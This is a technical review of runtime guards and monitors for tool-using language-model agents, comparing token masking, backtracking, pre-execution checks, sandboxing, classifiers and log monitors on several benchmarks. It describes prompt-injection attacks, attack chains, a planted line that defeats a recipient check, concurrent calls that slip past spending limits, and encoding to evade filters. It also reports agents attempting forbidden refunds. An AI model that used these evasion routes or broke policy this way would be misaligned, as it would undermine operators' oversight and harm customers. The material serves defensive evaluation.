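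The published averages are easy to misread. In the abstract of the first preprint, Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised Sonnet's conformance from 77.4% to 100%. The 77.4% matches an average over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. On the 165 ordinary tasks, Sonnet conformed about 86% of the time without a guard. They also report in that abstract that Sonnet's utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference instead gives 66.1% to 69.3%, which matches the table if each task has equal weight.

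### Results on adversarial tasks

With Agent-C, every agent had 100% conformance and 0% harm on the adversarial tasks. The other results were:

| Agent | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail harm | Airline conformance | Airline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 98.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 0% |
| | DynaGuard | 66.7% | 19.6% | 90.2% | 0% |
| | None | 70.6% | 13.7% | 84.3% | 5.9% |
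| Qwen3-14B | AgentSpec | 84.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| | DynaGuard | 66.2% | 11.8% | 100% | 0% |
| | None | 60.4% | 22.9% | 74.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentSpec | 82.4% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| | DynaGuard | 66.3% | 13.9% | 72.1% | 6.0% |
| | None | 52.9% | 17.7% | 62.1% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | None | 70.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 2.0% |

Of the unguarded agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest retail conformance on ordinary tasks and the lowest on adversarial ones, where it conformed in only 4 of 17 tasks and did harm in 5. In the PayPal task, it tried to process the forbidden refund even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the customer to a human employee. Both commercial models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for today's strongest models.

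These percentages come from very few tasks. One task out of 17 is worth 5.9 percentage points, and AgentSpec's 2.0% harm with Qwen3-32B is one session out of 51. Some results can't come from all 17 tasks. For example, 85.7% with no variation between runs fits 12 tasks out of 14, so a few tasks seem to be missing from the averages.

The 0% harm for Agent-C follows from its 100% conformance, because only a session that breaks the policy can count as harmful.

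### What the conformance score measures

Kamath and colleagues say only that they analysed each trace after the agent had finished, not which rules they used for scoring. If they used the rules that Agent-C enforces, its design largely guarantees the 100% score, because Agent-C runs a call only after the solver has approved it under those rules. For rules such as "authenticate before reading an order", every session then conforms, even one that ends in an error. The result is still a useful test of the implementation, since a lower score would reveal a bug in the software or in the proof, but it can't show that the rules match the written policy.

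The score also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, although the retail policy forbids invented information and subjective recommendations.

The scoring rules could also affect the other agents' results. Agent-C's rules require a call to `action_confirmed` before any change to the database. If the scorer also required this call, an agent that got the customer's "yes" in conversation but didn't record it would count as breaking the policy. This might partly explain why the small unguarded models had low conformance.

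The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules. In one session, a user named Sophia Hernandez asked for a refund on someone else's order. The agent under AgentSpec identified her correctly, then read the order without checking who owned it. A developer could add this check to AgentSpec as a custom function with database access. The conformance gap therefore reflects both AgentSpec's language and the rules used in the test.

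A separate scorer avoids this circularity but can still miss errors. Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR with the benchmarks' own evaluators and found a flaw in one of them, SOP-Bench. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass the results to a registration tool. The benchmark's version of this tool returns the correct stored answer whatever the agent enters, and the evaluator checks only the tool's output. Without a shield, 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful contained a registration whose inputs didn't match the lookups, as did 48% of those for Llama 3.1. With MENTOR's text feedback, no successful run contained such a mismatch, because one of MENTOR's rules blocks these registrations. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

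### Time and memory

For Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues report these averages per task over both domains:

| Guard | Time, ordinary tasks | Time, adversarial tasks | GPU memory, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 333 s | 28 s | 67.7 GB |
| AgentSpec | 409 s | 25 s | 67.7 GB |
| Agent-C | 480 s | 50 s | 69.7 GB |
| DynaGuard | 494 s | 44 s | 81.4 GB |

Agent-C made an ordinary task take 44% longer. The relative slowdown was larger with smaller models. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B took 331 seconds with Agent-C and 149 without a guard, and Qwen3-14B also took about twice as long.

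On ordinary tasks, agents wrote fewer tokens per model call with Agent-C than without a guard (362 against 389 for Qwen3-32B in retail). The extra time they took with Agent-C must therefore come from something other than longer outputs per call, such as additional model calls, the solver or the software that controls generation.

Agent-C needs little extra memory because it doesn't run a second language model. DynaGuard runs a judge with eight billion parameters, so the extra memory it needs is proportionally largest when the agent is small. With Qwen3-8B as the agent on retail tasks, DynaGuard used 61.8 GB and Agent-C used 20.2 GB.

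### Backtracking compared with reprompting

The results so far compare whole systems, so they don't show whether it helps to intervene during generation. Agent-C could owe its advantage to its rules and its solver alone. To separate the two, Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with both of Agent-C's algorithms on the ordinary tasks. One backtracks within the model's output, and the other discards the whole answer and sends the input again. Token counts are averages per agent invocation:

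| Domain | Method | Utility | Input tokens | Output tokens | Rejected output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Backtracking | 42.1% | 4,156 | 359 | 18 |
| Retail | Reprompting | 36.5% | 5,437 | 600 | 257 |
| Airline | Backtracking | 39.3% | 3,885 | 415 | 23 |
| Airline | Reprompting | 36.7% | 6,522 | 899 | 498 |

Conformance was 100% with both backtracking and reprompting, so backtracking saves tokens but doesn't strengthen the guarantee. In the retail domain, the model wrote about 340 accepted tokens per invocation with either method, and almost all of the difference in total output was text that Agent-C discarded. In the airline domain, more than half of the output under reprompting was discarded.

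The evidence on utility is weaker. The gap is about six tasks in retail and just over one in the airline domain, both measured with one small model. The reprompting algorithm is also a weak baseline, because it repeats the same input without explaining the rejection. A developer who can't backtrack would more likely tell the model what was wrong.

### MENTOR's token shield compared with text feedback

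Anand and colleagues tested that alternative. MENTOR's text feedback blocks a finished call that would break a rule, quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. The token shield gives the same advice but also masks forbidden tokens and boosts helpful ones while the model writes its next call.

Most of the tests used MANTRA, which Anand and colleagues also built. Its four domains contain 191 tasks, and the retail and airline domains are adaptations of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Agents had five attempts at each task. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, as a simple average over the four domains:

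| Agent | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | MENTOR, text feedback | MENTOR, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46% | 34% | 48% | 66% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 37% | 56% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62% | 45% | 65% | 68% | 65% |

Both forms of MENTOR helped every agent, and the strongest agent gained the least. With text feedback, Qwen3-8B did better than two commercial models without a shield, GPT-5.4 mini (57%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (61%). Text feedback raised GPT-5.4 mini to 69% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67%.

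A travel-booking task illustrates why MENTOR's suggestions help. The user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, but the manual allows only economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those runs the agent then booked no flight. MENTOR suggested the same booking in economy class.

A stricter measure is the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded. It separates the two shields more clearly:

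| Agent | Shield | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | τ²-retail | τ²-airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Text | 21% | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| | Token | 38% | 42% | 30% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 | Text | 77% | 79% | 25% | 66% |
| | Token | 57% | 65% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen3 | Text | 64% | 77% | 26% | 57% |
| | Token | 55% | 37% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6 | Text | 70% | 65% | 39% | 64% |
| | Token | 66% | 58% | 18% | 55% |

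The standard errors are between four and eight points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, text feedback was never worse than the token shield for Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6, and the token shield was better for Llama 3.1 in all four domains. On single attempts, Llama 3.1 succeeded about equally often with either shield, so the token shield mainly made it more consistent.

For example, in one Sneaky Sasquatch task, the agent has to treat a patient with low magnesium by giving a suitable food, but it must check the inventory first. Without a shield, Llama 3.1 gave the patient milk immediately and failed every time. With text feedback, MENTOR blocked the call and told the agent to check the inventory. Llama 3.1 instead listened to the patient again, tried another forbidden call and repeated the blocked one. The run ended with the patient untreated. The token shield masked the tool for giving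 food and boosted the inventory check. The agent then checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

Llama 3.1 did respond to text feedback on another benchmark, AgentOrca. On the bank tasks, its five-out-of-five score rose from 0% to 76% with text feedback but only to 43% with the token shield. On the healthcare tasks, it rose from 0% to 85% and 59%, respectively. Text feedback also outperformed the token shield for the other three agents. The difference from MANTRA may partly be because agents could make up to 200 calls per task on AgentOrca but only 40 on MANTRA, which gave Llama 3.1 more chances to act on the feedback.

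The token shield can also be slow. With it, Llama 3.1 took 2.3 seconds per proposed call on the Operations tasks, compared with 0.7 with text feedback and 0.6 without a shield. Qwen3's time per call hardly changed, but on τ²-airline it proposed 14.2 calls per task with the token shield, compared with 4.2 with text feedback, so a task took about three times as long. In both versions, the labeler also cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task with GPT-4.1.

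### Why the two comparisons differ

Agent-C did better when it intervened in the model's output, while MENTOR usually did better when it only gave advice. The results probably differ mainly because the studies compared intervention with different alternatives. Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with a silent retry, whereas Anand and colleagues compared a token shield with feedback that names the broken rule and a way forward. Both results can be true, since backtracking may be better than a silent retry, and clear feedback may be better than a token shield for a model that can use the feedback.

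Agent-C lets the model finish a call and choose again if that call is rejected, whereas MENTOR changes the probabilities before the model chooses. Because MENTOR's token shield includes the text advice, a lower score than with the advice alone means that changing the probabilities did more harm than good.

Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5, which was strong enough to raise a helpful token's probability from 5% to about 37%. If the agent didn't make the call, the next boost would raise such a token from 5% to more than 50%. There may have been a good reason for a capable model to do something else first. The model may also be less able to fill in the arguments of a call it would not otherwise have made.

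A sampling setting could have contributed too. Models usually run with a cutoff, called top-p, that excludes the least probable tokens. Anand and colleagues turned off this cutoff for the token shield, so it couldn't remove tokens the shield allowed, but left it at its default for text feedback. Agents with the token shield could therefore pick very improbable tokens elsewhere in their output.

The two studies disagree less on retail and airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, where their experiments overlap most. In MANTRA's versions of these domains, the token shield had a higher five-out-of-five score with this model than text feedback did, although text feedback did better on single attempts in the airline domain. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

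A direct test would compare backtracking, a silent retry and specific advice using the same model and rules. Neither paper includes one. Anand and colleagues report that they left Agent-C out of their experiments because its code was not available. Until someone runs this test, the main arguments for token-level enforcement are that it saves tokens and that weak models don't reliably follow advice. For stronger models, a pre-execution check with good feedback did at least as well in most of MENTOR's tests, and it doesn't need access to token probabilities.

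### Blocking and training with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez tested whether blocking helps larger models, using artificial tasks that need no outside knowledge. The tools have names such as `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic. A typical task is to get a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. The 12 task types have five levels of difficulty and require 2 to 50 tool calls. Each of seven models completed 360 runs per setting.

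AgentLTL scores a run by the weighted share of its rules that the trace satisfies:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Unlike Agent-C's conformance, this score gives partial credit. A rule about the overall order of calls has weight 4, and a rule about exact argument values has weight 1. In one of the paper's examples, the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that broke only the rule about overall order would score 1 − 4/46.5, or about 0.91.

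AgentLTL's two blocking settings differ in how they handle repeated violations. "Block-and-warn" rejects the call with a warning, but if the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, AgentLTL treats the repeat as deliberate and runs it. "Soft-block" has no such exception and ends the run if the model keeps breaking the same rule, with a limit of three violations.

| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
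|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved five of the seven models and raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.85. The two models whose scores fell had started with the highest scores. Soft-block had a slightly lower average than no blocking, because an agent whose run ends early can't recover and make the remaining calls.

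AgentLTL enforces and scores the same rules, yet no model reached a perfect score of 1.0. It can block a call that would permanently violate a rule, but it can't make the model carry out a missing step. A perfect score is guaranteed only if the system can enforce every scored rule.

Because of this overlap, the share of correct final answers is a more independent measure of whether blocking helps. Block-and-warn raised that share by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Compliance and correctness often diverge. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.874 but answered correctly in only 43%. Most violations concerned the order of calls. Models sometimes sent several calls at once when the procedure required them one at a time, which can break the required order without making the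 answer wrong.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. The training set had 300 simplified tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and the rest came equally from the correctness of the answer and the similarity of the trace to a reference solution. Training took about 317 hours on one desktop AI computer. The trained model then ran without any blocking:

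| Test set | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Task patterns not in training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Tool names not in training | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 after training. Before training, the model often cycled through the tools without making progress. The gains on unfamiliar patterns and tool names suggest that it learned something general about following procedures. But the reward also counted correct answers and matches to the reference trace, so the experiment doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed.

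Training also doesn't guarantee compliance in any particular session. With an average score of 0.775, the trained model still broke many rules, and it solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

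## Comparison with filtering after generation

"Filtering after generation" can refer to output filters, pre-execution checks or log monitors, which differ in what they can promise.

An output filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether a text is harmful. It can guarantee only that it catches a certain share of harmful texts, and it wrongly blocks some harmless ones.

If a pre-execution check applies formal rules correctly and every call has to pass through it, no call that breaks a rule will run. A log monitor can determine exactly whether a session followed formal rules, including obligations, but only after the session ends.

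### Why a pre-execution check can be as safe as a token mask

A tool call is only text until the runtime passes it to the tool. Suppose the shop's assistant tries to read Sofia Li's order before anyone has authenticated. A token mask stops the assistant from writing the call, and a pre-execution check stops the tool from receiving it, so either one keeps the order from being read.

For any safety property on tool calls, a mask and a pre-execution check that use the same automaton give the same guarantee. The mask removes every token that could only lead to a call into a dead state, and the check refuses every such call once it is complete. With either method, the executed calls never reach a dead state, so the trace has no bad prefix. Agent-C's results agree with this. Its version for closed models cannot control individual tokens, but it reached the same 100% conformance as the version that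 backtracks.

Masking saves the tokens a model would use to generate a call that a filter then rejects, and it can help a weak model complete its task. But the stronger models in MENTOR usually did at least as well when a filter rejected the call and explained why as they did with masking. Neither method guarantees that the agent meets an obligation.

The argument assumes that the check examines exactly the action that runs, and that the facts behind the check's verdict still hold when it runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, an approval didn't cover what the agent then did, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The paper proposes checking authority at the moment an action takes effect.

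A check on the finished call can use more recent information than a mask computed at the start of the call. If an order ships while the model is still writing the cancellation, the mask relies on the old status, but the check can read the new one.

### When the text itself does the harm

A model's reply can do harm even if the model calls no tools. For example, if a shop's website displays a reply as the model writes it, and the reply contains a stranger's address, the customer can read the address before the reply is finished. A filter that waits for the end of the reply runs too late to keep the address secret.

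The website could hold back the reply until the filter has checked it, but the customer would see a blank screen in the meantime. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token reply takes ten seconds to generate. A compromise is to display the text one or two sentences behind the model, which works only if the filter can recognise the harm within that window.

Masking suits streamed text because it blocks disallowed tokens before the model generates them, but the developer must be able to express the rule in terms of tokens or words. Backtracking is less suitable because the customer may read a sentence before the system deletes it. To prevent this, a system that backtracks over text also has to delay showing it.

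### What text classifiers can judge

Formal rules work on facts that a program can compute, such as a tool's name or an order's owner. Whether a reply is misleading or insulting depends on its meaning, and the same harmful advice can be worded in many ways. A classifier can learn to recognise such content from examples.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's replies. The second updates its estimate of whether a reply is harmful at every token, so it can stop the reply partway through. Of 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional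 Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a classifier that checks each reply together with the conversation before it, and reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

These are low error rates for a chatbot, but errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes an example from Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker can raise the error rate by finding one wording that the classifier misses and using it repeatedly.

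Any filter with much less computing power than the model it filters can't catch all harmful content, because a user can have the model write in a code that the filter can't decode.

AWS's "Automated Reasoning checks" use logic to check a finished answer. They translate it into if-then statements and compare those with a formal policy. A shop could use them to check whether an answer about its returns policy is correct. The checks only report their findings, so the developer's software must decide whether to deliver the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for clarification. They also depend on translating ordinary language accurately, just as MENTOR depends on its labeler.

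Developers can also use classifiers on tool calls. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools, where a rule uses a content filter to block requests. This check can act before the tool runs, but the content filter can still misclassify requests.

### How much of a policy formal checks can cover

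A company has to know how many of its rules it can enforce formally before it can decide how much to leave to classifiers. Researchers sorted the requirements in three benchmarks for tool-using agents (τ²-bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench) and found that symbolic checks, meaning ordinary program logic without a language model, could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks that use few resources, so about 4% of all requirements needed more elaborate symbolic checks.

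That leaves about a quarter of the requirements without a symbolic guarantee. The ban on subjective recommendations in τ-bench's shop is probably a rule of this kind, because no tool call or database entry shows whether a recommendation is subjective.

Symbolic checks improved agents' safety and security on all three benchmarks without reducing their success at tasks, and often increased it. But these benchmarks are unusual in having requirements precise enough to analyse. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks reviewed in the same study, 61% had no stated requirements and another 24% had only high-level goals. For most benchmarks, we therefore can't determine what share of the requirements a formal check could guarantee.

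### Five general rules tested on attack logs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well temporal rules detect attacks when the rules aren't tailored to a particular application. It uses logs from three benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, and its main results come from the first two. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in material such as emails to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful final call.

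They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data and to time limits. An existing program called MonPoly then checked the rules against STAC's logs. Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data to others
- changing a device or its settings

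| Logs | Runs in which a rule was broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, at the harmful final call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

Two other monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the errors probably come from the rules and the logs rather than the logic engine.

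A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for automatic blocking. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable only for choosing runs for a person to review. The main problem is that AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so a rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment, including those the user asked for. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments, they flagged 16.5% and 11.1%. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about the value of temporal logic.

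A monitor can also miss an attack when the log contains an approval. In one STAC attack chain, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. The confirmation satisfies the rule, so the monitor raises no alarm. Agent-C's `action_confirmed` has the same weakness.

The software that converts tool calls into events can also cause errors. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to recognise approvals, and one of them, `ack`, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this and a similar mistake, the detection rate on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and the false alarm rate fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

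More specific rules can make better use of the history, for example by requiring that a payment's recipient appear earlier in the trace. A simple version of this check is easy to defeat, because an attacker who can write into a document the agent reads can put the recipient's name there. One planted line defeated this kind of check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the recipient to the lookup that produced it, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. Agent-C's login rule already works this way, taking the customer's ID from the output of a named lookup tool.

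In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent broke a rule before the final harmful tool call, and in another 17.7% it first broke a rule at that call. A check that runs before each tool call executes would be in time for both groups. An employee who receives alerts could act only in the first group, and would usually have little time, because the median warning came one tool call ahead.

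Kekatos and colleagues worked only with recorded runs, so these figures don't show what would happen if blocking were on. A blocked agent might find another way to cause the same harm, or finish the user's task without the blocked call.

### VIGIL and Tether

VIGIL's rules come from the written instructions for each agent skill, a package of tools and guidance for a particular kind of task. Li and colleagues tested it on 152 labelled runs from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and Skill-Inject. VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 15.8 points higher than that of the best competing system.

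The solver's exact logic doesn't prevent such errors. The labels indicate whether a run violated the written instructions, but the solver checks a translation of those instructions against a simplified record of the run, and a mistake in the translation or the record can produce a wrong verdict. VIGIL also assumes that the record is complete, so it can't detect what a script does internally.

Li and colleagues then applied VIGIL to 216 runs of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34. One of them revealed a defect in how NVIDIA's skills fit together, which NVIDIA acknowledged. A monitor is useful for finding defects like this even when nobody wants it to block anything.

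*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles the scripts that VIGIL can't inspect. A shell command can do almost anything, and its text may not reveal what. To prevent lasting harm before the check, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and uses a proxy to hold back outgoing network traffic. It also records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. If the observed effects comply with the policy, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

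In their main example, an agent may upload a status report to a website but must not upload a confidential list of the company's servers:

1. The agent uploads the report.
2. It copies the confidential list over the report.
3. It uploads the report again with the same command as in step 1.

Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. It labels each file by sensitivity, and copying the list in step 2 transfers the label to the report. The label also carries over when the data passes through temporary files. One short rule, "upload only public files", therefore covers chains of any length. A rule about the order of calls would have to describe every route the data could take.

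System calls don't show exactly which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

| Benchmark | Attack runs | Harmless runs | In-scope attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
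| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The 100% applies only to in-scope attacks, meaning those that Tether was able to model, and not to every attack in the benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks through services that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background programs, as well as attacks that violate no rule about data or access. Tether can block an untraced service completely, but it can't tell which uses of it are harmless.

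### AWS Greenlight and rules about session history

AWS announced Greenlight in early December 2026 and offers it as a preview. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning (logical proof by computer) then checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways an agent could reach something it shouldn't. A team can see which recorded calls a rule change would have blocked before accepting it.

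Approved rules go to AgentCore Gateway or to a sandbox, Strands Box. Greenlight is therefore a pre-execution check and doesn't control which tokens the model writes. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the gateway intercepts and evaluates each tool request before allowing or denying access. AWS says elsewhere that it places the rules there so that the model can't bypass the checkpoint and a company can verify the rules independently of the agent's code. This protection covers only tools the agent reaches through the gateway.

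Greenlight's rules can refer to earlier steps in a task, according to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). AWS's *Temporal policies*, part of the gateway's documentation, introduces Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on a session's history. A condition can require that a certain event happened within a given period, that something has held since an event, or that a count or total stays below a limit.

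AWS's examples include a rule that resembles the shop's login rule. AWS shows a policy that permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier balance check returned. If the shop's order tool took the customer's ID as an argument, a similar rule could be:

```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"get_order_details",
        resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"find_user_id_by_email"::response{
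      eventResource: resource,
      output.userId: context.input.userId
    }
};
```

The rule permits the read if a lookup in the past hour returned the same customer ID. A failed lookup returns no matching ID, so it doesn't count. But the model could supply Sofia Li's ID with another customer's order number, so the order tool would have to check that the order belongs to her. Agent-C does this check with `state(...)`.

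Dogwood's temporal conditions can only check past events, so they can require a login before a read but not a confirmation after a return. AWS also limits each policy to three temporal operators and each condition to a window of 24 hours, which should be enough for most customer service sessions.

Calls that run at the same time can defeat a spending limit, as InfoQ (2026) explains using AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. Suppose the limit is $5,000 and the rule adds up completed transfers. None has completed when the gateway checks the three requests, so the total is zero and the gateway allows all three, letting the agent transfer $6,000. A rule that adds up requests instead of completed transfers avoids the problem.

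If the assistant requests the lookup and the order at the same moment, the login rule fails in the safer direction, because the gateway has no lookup result yet and denies the read. The same contrast appears when an agent starts a new session. The caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. The customer has to authenticate again, but the count toward any per-session limit also restarts from zero, as with Agent-C.

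Greenlight's proofs depend on the same assumptions as Agent-C's. CBINEWS reports that Greenlight's analysis assumes the tools' results are true, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Dickson adds that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent, but not that they are the right rules.

### Choosing a method for the shop assistant

| Approach | What it examines | When it acts | What it can promise | Main drawback |
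|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask (TRIDENT, MENTOR's token shield) | Possible next tokens | Before the model writes a token | Text or calls that satisfy the rules the mask can express | Needs access to token probabilities and can distort the model's choices |
| Backtracking (Agent-C) | A finished call and the trace | Before the tool runs | No call that breaks a formal rule runs | Needs control of the generation process |
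| Pre-execution check (VIGIL, ContrAgent, Greenlight) | A finished call and, where rules need it, the trace | Before the tool runs | No call that breaks a formal rule runs | The model has to write a rejected call again |
| Sandbox check (Tether) | The effects of a trial run | Before the effects become permanent | No traced effect breaks a formal rule | False alarms, and no detailed view of outside services |
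| Text classifier | The meaning of a text | During generation or before delivery | A low rate of errors, on text like its test data | Misses some harmful text and blocks some harmless text |
| Log monitor (MonPoly, ContrAgent) | The whole trace | After the session | An exact verdict on formal rules, including obligations | Prevents nothing in that session |

If the shop uses a commercial model without access to its token probabilities, it can't use masking or Agent-C's backtracking, but it doesn't need them for safety. It can put a pre-execution check between the assistant and its tools, with rules for authentication, order ownership and refund methods. When the check blocks a call, it should return the rule the call would break and a permitted alternative, as MENTOR's text feedback does.

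A simple automaton would be enough to check the order of the calls, and a few database queries would be enough to check the data. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent's automaton checks take orders of magnitude less time per call than the language-model judges and other guards they compared it with. The shop doesn't need Tether either, as long as the assistant can't run shell commands.

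The returns tool should send the confirmation itself, so that the assistant doesn't have to. To enforce the ban on subjective recommendations, the website needs a classifier on the assistant's replies. Most customer service replies are short, so the website can hold each one until the classifier has checked it. At 50 tokens per second, a 60-token reply would take 1.2 seconds to generate.

The shop should first run the rules on live sessions for a while, logging the results without blocking any calls. AWS's gateway has a log-only mode for this. Employees can review the calls the rules would have blocked and correct any rules that would have stopped honest customers. After launch, a nightly check of the logs can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single call, such as customers abandoning the chat after several refusals.

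If the shop instead ran a small open-weight model on its own computers, and the model kept repeating blocked calls, as Llama 3.1 did in some of MENTOR's tests, the shop could add a token mask for forbidden tool names. It should still keep the pre-execution check, because a mask on tool names doesn't restrict whose order the assistant reads.
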